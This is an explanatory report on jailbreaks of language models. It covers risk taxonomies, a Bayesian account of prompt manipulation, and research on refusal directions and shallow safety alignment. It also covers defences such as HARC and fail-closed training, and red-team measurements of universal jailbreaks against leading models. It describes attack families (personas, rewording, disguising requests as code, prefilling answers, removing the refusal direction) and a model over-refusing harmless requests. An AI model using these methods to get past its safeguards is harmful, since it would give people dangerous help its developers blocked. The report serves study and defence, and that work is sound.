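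IBM's output entries fit this case imperfectly. "Harmful output" covers only language that leads to physical harm, a definition that IBM's *Harmful output risk for AI* already used in February 2025. "Spreading toxicity" includes obscene content but focuses on recipients, who here are the worker's friends. "Nonconsensual use" is the only one of the three that deals with the person depicted, but it focuses on deepfakes spreading disinformation and possibly damaging her reputation. That misses much of the wrong, since a sexual image can humiliate someone even if everyone who sees it knows it is fake.

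### Do the schemes really disagree?

Slattery and colleagues argue that researchers, policymakers and companies use inconsistent terms for AI risks, which makes a coordinated response harder. They compare the problem to what psychologists call "jingle-jangle fallacies", in which people give different things the same name or the same thing different names. "Privacy", for example, can mean preventing a model from leaking its training data or protecting citizens from government surveillance.

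One defence of having different schemes is that they serve different users. A security engineer needs to know how an attack works to block it, and the method of blocking it may be the same whatever the attacker wanted. A compliance officer needs to know which risks apply to a planned product. People who test models need rules for judging individual answers, and the categories of AILuminate, a safety benchmark that IBM has included in its mapping tool, supply them. For instance, an acceptable answer may contain information about violent crimes but may not enable, encourage or endorse them. Neither a list of attack techniques nor IBM's atlas could replace that rule.

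This defence works for most of the table. Two schemes contradict each other only if they classify the same aspect of an incident in incompatible ways, and "jailbreak" describes the technique while "abusive content" describes the output. Forcing everyone to use one set of categories would be a mistake, because a scheme that sorted only by technique would be useless to someone trying to count victims.

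Readers' different needs are a weaker reason for taxonomies to define the same term differently. Suppose a bank's chatbots have ten incidents in a year, seven involving users who manipulated their own prompts and three involving instructions planted in emails. All ten are prompt injections under OWASP's broad definition, but only the three email incidents are under the authorship-based definition. If a regulator combined reports from banks that used different definitions, the total would be meaningless.

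Timing also causes confusion between taxonomies. IBM classifies data bias as a training data risk, but its own mapping tool links data bias to MIT's "post-deployment" code, presumably because the unfair results appear after launch. Both choices are defensible, since IBM's types record where a risk originates and MIT's timing code records when it occurs. A reader who took both to mean "when the problem happens" would think one was wrong.

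Even within one scheme, the cause assigned to an incident can depend on whether someone looks up the manipulated prompt or the harmful output. IBM links "toxic output" to MIT's code for risks that an AI system causes, and evasion attacks to the code for risks that humans cause intentionally. It does not link jailbreaking to the AI code. In the case of the abusive message to the neighbour, looking up the message gives AI as the cause, while the natural coding of the jailbreak gives a human. Any scheme that codes descriptions of risks and then has people apply the codes to incidents has this weakness.

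I think the defence is right that organisations can keep their own risk categories, but wrong about vocabulary. Different categories are workable as long as each incident report records separately who wrote the manipulated text, what the model produced, and who was harmed. Anyone could then translate the report into their own scheme. A report that records only "prompt injection" can't be translated reliably, because it leaves out information required to classify the incident under other schemes.

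### Risk Atlas Nexus

IBM developed a set of open-source tools called Risk Atlas Nexus, now also called AI Atlas Nexus, in response to the growing number of taxonomies. It keeps each taxonomy intact and stores links between their entries in a knowledge graph, a database of items and the relationships between them. In November 2025, the graph held 556 risks. IBM's list of sources includes its own atlas, the MIT repository, NIST AI 600-1, the OWASP list and several sets of categories for testing or filtering model output, but not MITRE ATLAS.

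A link between two entries can be one of five types: exact match, close match, broader, narrower or related. IBM's entry on environmental impact has an exact match in NIST's guide. "Toxic output" has 13 links but no exact match; two are close and eleven are only related. Recording these differences is more honest than merging the entries because it lets users see how much meaning might be lost between taxonomies.

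The links also help a company find ways to address a risk. Suppose a company building a chatbot is concerned about toxic output. IBM's entry for that risk has no recommended actions attached, but it links to two close matches in NIST's guide. The entry for dangerous, violent or hateful content has 30 recommended actions, and the one for obscene, degrading or abusive content has 14. Nexus can also connect risks to detectors, which are models that screen inputs or outputs for particular problems.

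Nexus can also partly automate choosing the relevant risks. A user describes the planned product, and a language model suggests which entries apply. Bagehorn and colleagues present this as a way to save effort, but say that compliance still requires human oversight and manual verification. They don't report a test of how often the suggestions are right, so it's hard to say how much checking a company would need to do.

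The links also need checking. NIST's category for obscene and abusive imagery explicitly includes nonconsensual intimate images of adults, so it is the natural starting point for the case of the colleague. In the November 2025 data, that category has no direct link to IBM's entry on nonconsensual use, but it does link to IBM's entry on "human exploitation", which Nexus records as a narrower kind of obscene content. Bagehorn and colleagues define human exploitation as poor pay, working conditions and health care for the people who help to train AI models, so whoever made the link may have taken "exploitation" in its sexual sense. A user can still reach the right entry in two steps, through AILuminate's category for sex-related crimes, but only if she already knows that the direct link is wrong.

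## How can a prompt change a model's behaviour when its weights stay the same?

Risk taxonomies record that a prompt led a model to produce harmful content, but they don't explain why the prompt worked. Since the weights are fixed, the explanation must be in how the model responds to different contexts.

### Context as evidence

A model pretrains on text by many kinds of writers, including some who answer any question and some who decline to discuss certain subjects. To predict the next token well, the model has to infer from the text so far what kind of writing it is continuing. It still does this after further training turns it into a chatbot.

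One can therefore describe a model statistically as a mixture of behaviours, each with its own share of the probability. Take just two behaviours, complying with a harmful request and refusing it. Refusal training makes the complying share very small. The context then changes the shares according to Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

odds of complying after the text = odds before the text × likelihood ratio

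The likelihood ratio is the probability that a writer who complies would produce the text, divided by the probability that a writer who refuses would produce it. A ratio above 1 favours complying.

Suppose the odds start at 999 to 1 against the model complying. A user then adds passages to the prompt, each three times as likely to appear in text where the model complies as in text where it refuses, given everything before it. Six passages multiply the odds of complying by 3⁶ = 729. The odds are then 999 to 729 against, and the probability of complying is 729 ÷ (729 + 999), or about 42%. A seventh passage raises it to about 69%.

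| Passages added | Probability of complying |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.9% |
| 4 | 7.5% |
| 6 | 42% |
| 7 | 69% |
| 10 | 98% |

Each passage is weak evidence on its own, but the ratios multiply. The probability stays low for a while and then rises quickly. A tester who stopped after four passages would see the model refuse more than nine times out of ten and might conclude that this kind of prompt doesn't work.

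Evidence can also favour refusing. A cautious system prompt lowers the odds of complying, and so does an earlier refusal in the same conversation, because a writer who has just declined will probably decline again. If that earlier refusal is nine times as likely to come from a writer who will refuse as from one who will comply, it cancels the effect of two of the passages in the example.

The mixture is a way of describing the probabilities that the model's weights produce, not a calculation the model carries out as a separate step. It is useful only if real models behave roughly as it predicts.

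### A theorem about the limits of alignment

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, turned this description into a theorem. They give every sentence a score for some behaviour, such as politeness, from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). A model's score is the average over the sentences it would produce. They then write the model's distribution over text, P, as a mixture:

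P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here P₋ is a badly behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the share of the bad component before anyone enters a prompt.

The theorem makes two assumptions about these components. The first is that the bad component's average score is no higher than some negative number γ, whatever the prompt. The second is that the two components remain distinguishable. Each new sentence drawn from the bad component must add, on average, more than a fixed amount β to the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, however many sentences came before it. In the example above, each passage adds log 3, or about 1.1.

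Under these assumptions, a prompt exists that brings the model's average score below γ + ε, for any positive ε, however small. The number of sentences it needs is at most

(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

Because α appears inside a logarithm in this formula, even a large cut in α forces the manipulator to add only a few passages. In the example, cutting the initial probability of complying with a plain request from one in a thousand to one in a million raises the number of passages needed to pass even odds from seven to thirteen. Only an α of exactly zero would rule the behaviour out, and refusal training doesn't achieve that.

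Wolf and colleagues prove similar results for some common precautions. If the deployer puts a protective prompt first, the manipulator needs extra text roughly in proportion to that prompt's length. In a conversation, the manipulator also has to outweigh the model's own well-behaved replies. If the deployer generates n answers and shows only the best-behaved one, the bound rises by only (log n)/β sentences.

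Wolf and colleagues also tested the theory on Llama 2 13B, an open chat model from Meta. They fine-tuned a copy to be disagreeable, as a stand-in for the bad component, and fed text from the copy to the original. After about three sentences, close to what the theory predicted, the original's output resembled the copy's. A protective prompt delayed the change by about one sentence. From these tests and a similar one on hostility to immigration, they estimated β at between 5 and 20. Even at the lowest value, a single sentence multiplies the odds by about 150, which is why so few sentences were enough.

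Wolf and colleagues estimated that β was about five times higher for the chat model than for the pretrained model it came from. They conjecture that refusal training may make bad behaviour rarer but also make each sentence of a prompt more effective at bringing it out.

The paper concludes that any training that weakens a behaviour without removing it is unsafe against adversarial prompts. That conclusion depends heavily on the second assumption. Any distribution can be divided into two parts, but the parts may not stay distinguishable. In a chat, for instance, the user writes the manipulative text, and a model could in principle learn that users sometimes do this and that the assistant refuses anyway. The text would then be equally likely under both behaviours, so its likelihood ratio would be 1 and adding more of it would have no effect. The Llama 2 results suggest that this model hadn't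 fully learned to do this, but they don't show that no model can. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that their formula changes if β shrinks as the prompt gets longer.

The theorem also doesn't show how hard it is to find a working prompt. The proof constructs one by sampling from the bad component, which nobody can extract from a real model. The fine-tuned copy is a practical substitute, but making it required access to the weights, which a person with only a chat window doesn't have.

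Another limitation is that the guarantee covers only the next sentence. One rude remark would count as a failure, whereas useful instructions for a weapon would require many correct sentences in a row. Wolf and colleagues say the theory could use paragraphs instead, with different values for α and β. Finally, the theory describes a model on its own, but a deployer can still limit the length of prompts or put a filter between the model and the user.

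### Two gaps in safety training

The mixture account doesn't specify which kinds of text make a model more likely to comply. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gave an early answer based on how developers train models. It proposed that safety training fails in two ways.

The first is called "competing objectives". A chatbot's training rewards it for continuing text plausibly, following instructions and refusing harmful requests. These goals are usually compatible, but a prompt can make them conflict by combining a harmful request with harmless-looking instructions that are hard to follow while refusing. Refusing then means disobeying the instructions, which training also discourages.

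The second, "mismatched generalization", arises because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. A model may therefore learn to understand and answer requests in an unusual form without being trained to refuse harmful requests in that form.

Wei and colleagues tested both ideas on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, two of the best models of early 2023, using 32 harmful requests based on the developers' own safety tests. GPT-4 answered one request when asked plainly, eight when the researchers added instructions that competed with refusing, and none when they reversed those instructions. The effect must therefore have depended on what the instructions required, not just on the extra text.

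The evidence for mismatched generalization came partly from comparing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to interpret requests written in an unusual form. GPT-4 could interpret them and answered about a third, so its greater capability had created a weakness that GPT-3.5 Turbo didn't have.

Wei and colleagues argued that larger models and more data would not solve either problem. The first comes from what training rewards, and the second may get worse as models learn skills that safety training doesn't cover. They recommended "safety-capability parity", meaning that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. A simple filter, for example, can't catch a disguised request that only the more capable model can interpret.

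Claude v1.3 shows the difficulty of fixing weaknesses one at a time. Anthropic appears to have trained it to resist harmful role play. It refused every such attempt, and even a harmless request presented in the same way. But for each of the 32 requests, at least one of the other methods worked.

These results are now mainly of historical interest, since both companies have replaced the models several times. They were also indirect, because Wei and colleagues couldn't examine the weights or the training data. Their two categories are broad enough to fit almost any successful jailbreak after the fact, which makes the theory hard to refute. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the theory as a "prominent hypothesis" and considered the reasons for these failures insufficiently understood. Anthropic's experiment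 with ethical dilemmas also showed that safety training can generalize beyond its examples, so unfamiliar kinds of input don't always defeat it.

### The first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found a more specific weakness by comparing open chat models with the pretrained models they were made from. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* reports that safety training had changed mainly the first few tokens of the answer.

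The chat version of Llama 2 7B began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in reply to 96.1% of 330 harmful instructions. These stock openings make a harmful answer much less likely, even in a model without safety training. The pretrained Llama 2 7B, which had no such training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the same instructions, but the rate fell to 2.1% when Qi and colleagues supplied the opening words of an apologetic refusal. For Google's Gemma 7B, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Pretraining on ordinary text is enough for a model to learn that people who start by declining rarely go on to help.

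The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. Safety training can therefore bring the probability of a harmful answer close to zero by lowering only that of its first token. If something then causes the model's answer to start with that token, the rest of the harmful answer may be as probable as it was before the training.

To test whether the shortcut occurs in real models, Qi and colleagues compared a chat model with the pretrained model on a set of harmful answers. At each position in an answer, they measured how much the two models' next-token probabilities differed. The difference was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that.

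Training helps to explain this pattern. People who write example answers don't normally write one that starts to help with a crime and then stops to refuse. Reinforcement learning leaves a similar gap because it rewards or penalises answers that the model itself generates. Once the model almost always opens with a refusal, it hardly ever generates the middle of a harmful answer, so there is little opportunity to penalise that text.

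The mixture account fits these findings well, because each token the model produces becomes part of the context for the next. Suppose the odds are 999 to 1 against the model complying, and a cooperative opening is 10,000 times more likely if it is going to comply than if it is going to refuse. Once the model has produced that opening, the odds are about 10 to 1 in favour of complying. A manipulated prompt may therefore only need to influence the start of the answer.

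Qi and colleagues tested their explanation by trying to remove the supposed cause. They trained the chat version of Llama 2 7B on 256 artificial examples of answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. The table shows how often three kinds of attack succeeded before and after this training.

| What the attack exploits | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The first five tokens of a harmful answer are already in place | 42.1% | 2.8% |
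| Optimised text in the prompt makes a cooperative opening likelier | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Changes to the sampling step make unusual openings likelier | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model remained almost as useful on ordinary tasks. The large improvement from this training suggests that shallow refusals contribute to the success of these attacks. But the comparison model had received no extra training, so some of the improvement could have come from more practice at refusing. Optimised text also still worked about half as often as before, so shallowness is probably only part of the explanation.

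Later work supports the link between depth and resistance. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged training method that suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method between tokens 20 and 100 of the answer. The resulting models were also better at resisting attacks that supply the start of an answer.

### A direction for refusal

When a language model's weights stay the same, a prompt can change its behaviour only by changing its activations. Each layer of the model computes an activation, which is a long list of numbers, for every token in the text. These activations depend on the context and determine the probability of each possible next token.

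Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for the part of the activations that controls refusal. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the activations just after the instruction ended, where the answer was about to begin. They then averaged each group and subtracted:

r = mean activation for harmful instructions − mean activation for harmless instructions

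The result, r, is called the refusal direction. It is a list of numbers the same length as an activation, and can be pictured as an arrow from the typical harmless case to the typical harmful one. Each layer and token position gives a slightly different arrow, so Arditi and colleagues kept the one that controlled refusal best on a separate set of instructions.

A real activation contains thousands of numbers, but this invented example uses two. If the harmful average is (5, 2) and the harmless average is (1, 2), then their difference, r, is (4, 0). Only the first number distinguishes the groups. Adding r to a harmless activation of (1, 2) gives (5, 2), which matches the harmful average. Removing the direction from (5, 2) sets the first number to zero, leaving (0, 2).

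A difference between averages might be only a side effect of refusing, so Arditi and colleagues tested the effects of removing and adding the direction in 13 open chat models with between 1.8 billion and 72 billion weights. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. When the researchers removed the direction throughout the computation, refusals fell sharply and the models produced unsafe answers. When they added it at one layer, the models refused even harmless instructions. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

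These experiments show that the direction causes refusals. They don't show that prompts work by changing it, because the experimenters altered the activations directly, which a chatbot's user can't do. However, Arditi and colleagues also found that adding optimised strings of characters to prompts suppressed the direction. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) extracts a refusal direction in the same way from two newer models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and checks it with the same kinds of intervention.

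Refusal seems to depend on more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including those made for safety, for lack of ability, or because a request is unclear. Their directions differ, and the safety-related ones resemble each other more than they resemble the rest. Removing one direction also leaves other parts of the refusal mechanism in place. Yet pushing the model along any of these directions produces much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. *Minionese* (2026), which reviews this research, cites Wollschläger and colleagues, who found whole families of directions that can control refusal. The original experiments, which found a single direction, still stand, but they identified one effective control rather than the entire mechanism.

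### Recognising harm without refusing

A model might answer a harmful request because it doesn't detect the harm, or it might detect the harm and answer anyway. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these cases, building on a study by Zhao and colleagues that had found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal.

The harmfulness and refusal directions are each the difference between average activations for harmful and harmless prompts. The harmfulness direction comes from the last token of the user's request, and the refusal direction comes from a token just after it, where the application marks the end of the user's turn. Here, "recognising" harm means only that the model's activations point along the harmfulness direction. In Llama-3.1-8B the two directions are similar in the middle layers and diverge in the later ones, so one signal can be strong while the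 other is weak.

Chua and colleagues then examined successful jailbreaks from three families, in which the attacker asks the model to adopt a persona, rewords the request, or disguises the request as computer code.

| Family | Harm signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt | Harm signal during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | Present | Suppressed | Strong |
| Rewriting | Suppressed | Present | Strong |
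| Disguise as code | Suppressed | Suppressed | Weak |

When a prompt uses a persona, the model's harm signal is present but its refusal signal is missing. A disguised prompt looks much like a harmless one on both signals.

Chua and colleagues averaged the activations over the first 32 tokens of the answer to obtain the last column. For personas and rewriting, the harm signal during the answer was about as strong as in other harmful answers. The refusal signal also returned, but by then the model had started to comply. This matches what Qi and colleagues found, since a model with little training to stop halfway will probably continue.

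*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) also reports that the internal signs of harm grow clearer as a harmful answer gets longer, but they show up clearly only when the experimenters insert the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn. The signs were much weaker at the tokens of the answer itself, where Chua and colleagues measured them. Both papers find that information about the harm is present during the answer, but they differ on how easy it is to read from the answer's own tokens.

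The rewriting family is also hard to explain, because the model should refuse if the refusal signal is present and causes refusals. Chua and colleagues argue that suppressing either signal is enough for a jailbreak to succeed, but this is hard to reconcile with the finding that adding the refusal direction makes models refuse harmless requests. The signal may have been too weak, or refusing may require both signals.

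The proposed remedy, HARC, fine-tunes a model so that harmful inputs activate both directions together, in the prompt and during the answer. If manipulation works by separating the two directions, this should make it fail. Across four kinds of jailbreak, the average success rate fell from 43.0% to 9.2% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 63.2% to 13.3% on Qwen-2.5-7B. The fine-tuned models also refused fewer harmless requests than the originals on one test of over-refusal.

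The most convincing evidence for this explanation is HARC's poor result against requests disguised as code. HARC ties two signals together, which can't help if neither is active, so the explanation predicts little benefit against these requests. On Llama, HARC reduced their success rate only from 35% to 29%, while it reduced the rate for rewritten requests from 47% to 6%. A general increase in caution would not obviously produce this difference.

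Other comparisons support the explanation less strongly. Chua and colleagues also gave the models ordinary refusal training on the same data, without tying the signals together. This cut average attack success to 15.7% on Llama and 25.7% on Qwen, at least three-quarters of the improvement that HARC achieved, but the models also refused many more harmless requests. HARC avoids these extra refusals, but it includes a separate penalty for changing the model's answers to harmless requests, which may partly explain its better results.

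Versions of HARC that worked only on the prompt or only on the answer reduced attacks about as much as the full version, so the signals during the answer weren't essential. The full version's main advantage was fewer needless refusals. The tests didn't include attackers who knew about the defence and designed prompts against it.

### Backup signals

In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) argue that refusal in current models "fails open", because losing one signal is enough to make the model comply. In engineering, a system fails open if it allows access when a part breaks, and fails closed if it denies access. For example, an electric lock that opens in a power cut fails open.

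Researchers measured the refusal direction's activity in response to 200 harmful requests, first in plain form and then under six kinds of jailbreak. All six jailbreaks reduced this activity substantially, by up to 83%. This suggests that methods that look very different to a reader have a common effect inside the model. In separate tests on four models, removing the direction sharply increased harmful answers.

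One of the six was the rewriting method that had left the refusal signal active in Chua and colleagues' study. The two papers used partly different models, and Coalson and Hong averaged over all layers while Chua and colleagues concentrated on later ones. These differences might explain the conflicting results, but neither paper establishes whether they do.

To make refusal fail closed, Coalson and Hong train a model in rounds. In each round they find a direction that controls refusal, block it along with those from earlier rounds, and train the model to refuse without them, so it has to develop another way of refusing each time. They also train it to keep its original answers to harmless requests, since otherwise it could succeed by refusing everything.

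After ten rounds, the six attacks succeeded an average of 1.6% of the time across five models, compared with about 28% for the original models. The best competing defence had a rate of 2.1%, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.051). That defence doesn't deliberately create backup signals, so the low success rate alone is weak evidence that redundancy is the cause. Coalson and Hong's models had a clearer advantage on harmless requests, answering 88.5% of them compared with 77.6%.

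In a second, more direct test of the explanation, Coalson and Hong removed the ten directions one after another from their trained version of Llama 3 8B. With all ten gone, only 1% of harmful requests succeeded. When they did the same to a control model, trained with a similar procedure that blocked only the newest direction in each round, the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0% to 97%. Both models had learned several directions that could cause refusals, but only the first had learned to refuse without relying on any of them.

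Jailbreaks were also less able to suppress all the refusal signals at once. They weakened the first five directions by 10% to 58%, depending on the direction and the method, so some refusal signal always remained. The other five were barely active on any prompt. Coalson and Hong suggest that by the later rounds the model may be refusing in ways that a direction can't capture, in which case their training works partly through an unidentified mechanism.

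Redundancy also protected some models less than others. One attack succeeded 82% of the time against the original Gemma 2 9B and still succeeded 21.5% of the time against the trained version.

### One explanation or many?

The disagreement over rewriting may mean that jailbreaks have no single mechanism. In *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Ahuja (2026) argue that different methods may succeed by changing different concepts inside the model, and that the same method may work on requests about violence but not hacking. They therefore try to explain one successful jailbreak at a time.

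One method starts with two prompts, a plain request that the model refuses and a manipulated version that it answers. It then replaces small parts of the manipulated prompt's activations with the matching parts from the plain request. Each replacement changes one token's activations along one direction that researchers can interpret as a concept. The method chooses the replacement that should bring the first token of the answer closest to that of the original refusal, and repeats this until the model refuses.

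In a Llama chat model, about six such changes were enough on average to restore refusal, while earlier methods usually failed even after twenty. In the early layers, the most important changes were to the words of the request. In the later layers, they were almost all to punctuation and the tokens after the request, which suggests that information about the request has moved there by the time the model begins its answer.

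Six changes is a small number for a model whose activations contain thousands of numbers per token, so each jailbreak may have a fairly simple explanation. But Kumar and Ahuja have shown what would have made each prompt fail, which is slightly different from showing why it succeeded, because changes that restore refusal don't necessarily reverse what the prompt did. Similarly, a drug can lower a fever that wasn't caused by a lack of that drug.

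Their criticism is compatible with the broader accounts. Many prompts may weaken refusal, as Coalson and Hong found, but through different concepts earlier in the computation. The Bayesian account is even more general, because it describes how evidence changes the probabilities without specifying which activations represent that evidence.

### Open models and closed ones

All the experiments on activations used open models, whose weights anyone can download. The largest had about 72 billion weights. Results were similar across several companies' models, which suggests that these patterns don't depend on one developer's training. But they may not hold in the largest closed models, whose developers don't release the weights or publish the full details of their safety training.

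Larger models could be more or less vulnerable to manipulated prompts. Chua and colleagues found that larger open models complied with jailbreaks more often before any defence was applied, perhaps because they were better at interpreting the manipulated prompts. The defence HARC still cut the success rate of requests disguised as code from 68.8% to 24.2% on a 70-billion-weight Llama model. Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend that extends to much larger systems.

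The finding about the first few tokens is especially uncertain for models that write out hidden reasoning before they reply. Qi and colleagues studied Llama 2 and Gemma models, which begin their answers immediately. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before the first words the user sees, and it could work out in those tokens that a request is harmful. It could also write a mistaken argument for complying, which would then be part of the context for its answer.

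Outsiders can send prompts to a closed model and count the refusals, but the counts don't show whether a refusal came from the model or from a separate filter, or whether a successful jailbreak suppressed the harm signal, the refusal signal or both. Only the developers, and anyone they give access to the weights, can make the measurements needed to find out.

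## How often does prompt manipulation succeed against current models?

Testers usually measure how often prompt manipulation succeeds by the attack success rate, the share of manipulated requests that a judge counts as answered harmfully. Published rates for recent models range from about 2% to 100%, partly because some models resist manipulation better and partly because testers count different things.

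### What a success rate depends on

Suppose a tester tries ten manipulations on each of 100 harmful requests, and a judge counts 30 of the model's 1,000 answers as harmful. Those 30 answers come from 20 of the requests, and the most successful manipulation produced 12 of them. The tester could correctly report a success rate of 3% (30 of 1,000 attempts), 20% (20 of 100 requests answered at least once), or 12% (12 of 100 attempts with the most successful manipulation).

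Measured success rates depend on which requests a test uses, because safeguards are much stronger for some subjects than others. The Indian Express describes a 2025 test by researchers from the technology company Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania. Their attempts to elicit misinformation worked every time on chatbots from Meta and DeepSeek, and more than 80% of the time on models from Google and OpenAI. Getting help with weapons is usually harder. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the UK AI Security Institute's tests, Davies reports that getting past safeguards took five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content.

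Success rates also depend on the number of attempts, which developers report differently. VentureBeat compared developers' prompt injection tests and found that Anthropic gave success rates for Claude Opus 4.8 after 1, 10 and 100 attempts on one benchmark, while OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5. An attacker can also spread one attempt over several messages. Cisco (2026) compared success rates for single messages with those for longer conversations. They differed by 55 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro, and by 35 points in the opposite direction for Amazon's Nova Lite, so a ranking of models based on single messages can be wrong for longer conversations.

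Testers also have to decide whether to test the model alone or the whole product. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol without its surrounding monitors on prompts about severe biological misuse. The model gave unsafe answers to 5.7% of them, compared with 4.2% for GPT-5.5. A user of the finished product would also have to get past the monitors. Companies keep adjusting these outer safeguards, which may be why models' scores on a biosecurity test in SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* change from day to day.

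### Judges that count too much or too little

Early automated judges searched each answer for phrases such as "I can't help with that" and counted every answer without one as a success. This inflated success rates, because manipulated models often give answers that don't refuse but wouldn't help a criminal either, such as a vague summary, an answer to a different question or nonsense. StrongREJECT, a 2024 benchmark, corrected this by also scoring how specific and convincing each answer was. Many jailbreaks that had looked very effective scored much lower on it.

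Some testers still use keyword judges. Failure First (2026), a little-known research group, used a language model to recheck answers that its keyword judge had counted as compliant, and the model classified only 20.1% of them as compliant. The language model can also be wrong, but a gap that large makes success rates based on keywords alone hard to trust.

Keyword judges can also undercount successful attacks. A model may apologise and then give the harmful instructions anyway, which a keyword judge would record as a refusal. A better judge has to read the whole answer and compare it with what the attacker asked for. It also needs a threshold for success, because many answers are only partly helpful. A stricter threshold gives a lower success rate for the same answers.

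### FAR.AI's test of four leading models

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) compared the flagship models of four companies under nearly identical conditions in late June and July 2026. They work with FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation in Berkeley. They collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public papers, code repositories and forums, and wrote software to combine them. They tested each model on 1,000 random combinations and another 500 chosen by an experienced tester.

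The harmful requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. To save money, FAR.AI tested the combinations in stages. A combination first had to work on at least four of eight requests in a domain, and then on at least half of 24 others. FAR.AI tested the remaining combinations on all 72 requests in that domain, and called a combination a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 54 (75%). The first stage alone took 240,000 prompts.

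| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert-guided combinations | Total | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

About one in 16 random combinations was a universal jailbreak on Grok, and one in 56 on Gemini. When an expert chose the combinations, the share rose to 77% on Grok and 46% on Gemini. Both sets used the same building blocks, and the expert's advantage was mostly knowing which ones to leave out. Expert guidance worked best in the domains where random search had done well, so it seems to have exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently.

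The costs assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing models than as actual prices. For the two strongest models, the figure is a statistical lower bound on the cost of finding a universal jailbreak this way, if one exists. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), reports a lower cost for Grok, $24, in the cyber domain alone.

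The technical paper doesn't support the announcement's further claim that $58 was enough for an attack that worked on Grok "across every domain we tested". The paper counts a jailbreak as universal if it passes in at least one domain, and none of the 500 expert-guided combinations passed in biology on Grok 4.5. Ten had passed on the previous version, Grok 4.3, so xAI's biology safeguards had apparently improved. In the other four domains, the newer model did about as badly as the old one or worse.

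FAR.AI's automated judge scored each answer on how far it complied, how relevant it was to the request, and how much of the expected harmful content it contained. To count as a success, an answer had to pass on all three. To check the judge, members of FAR.AI's team labelled 600 answers by hand, and the judge's results matched their labels on 89%. The judge wrongly counted 2.3% of the harmless answers as successes, but it missed 23.6% of the real successes.

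Because the judge missed some successes, the threshold is stricter in practice than 75%. If the judge missed the same share for every attack, one that worked on 90% of requests would score only about 69% and would not count as universal. It would need a true success rate of about 98% to score 75%. In biology the judge missed a third of the successes, so on the same assumption even a perfect attack would fall short. The misses can't be spread that evenly, because ten biological jailbreaks on Grok 4.3 did meet the threshold. Still, a model can score zero in the table and have given a fair number of harmful answers.

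These errors are unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 448 to zero. In the first screening, FAR.AI also allowed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol less reasoning than Grok and Gemini, which should have made the two strong models easier to jailbreak. The test is much weaker evidence of how useful the answers were, because the judge checked whether they were specific and relevant but not whether they were accurate.

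### What no successes in 1,000 trials can show

The random combinations allow a simple calculation that the expert's choices don't, because they are a sample from a known pool. Let p be the share of combinations in the pool that are universal jailbreaks on a given model. The chance that 1,000 independent draws contain none is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

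The test found no successes, which implies with 95% confidence that at most about 0.3% of the pool works. If the share were higher, a test of this size would find at least one success more than 95% of the time. This assumes that the judge would detect a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI's judge missed many successes, so the real bound is looser.

A share of 0.3% could still mean 300,000 jailbreaks, since FAR.AI estimates that its building blocks allow more than 100 million valid combinations. That number is rough because the sample was spread evenly over 23 basic strategies, so the share of jailbreaks in it may differ from the share among all combinations. An attacker picking at random would probably need hundreds of tries to find a jailbreak, but one with a good idea of where to look might need far fewer.

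The bound also applies only to combinations of these 67 building blocks, so a technique outside that set could work every time without affecting the result.

### Why the UK institute still finds jailbreaks

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, often before release, jailbroke every system it tested, according to the summary of Davies's talk. The Decoder reports that the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, which worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI flagged, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version.

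GPT-5.6 did no better before its launch. Citing OpenAI's system card, the security vendor Penligent reports that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the specific attacks before release, but the institute expected more testing to find similar ones. OpenAI seems to agree, writing that some universal jailbreaks are likely to exist for any model and that it aims to make them slow and laborious to find.

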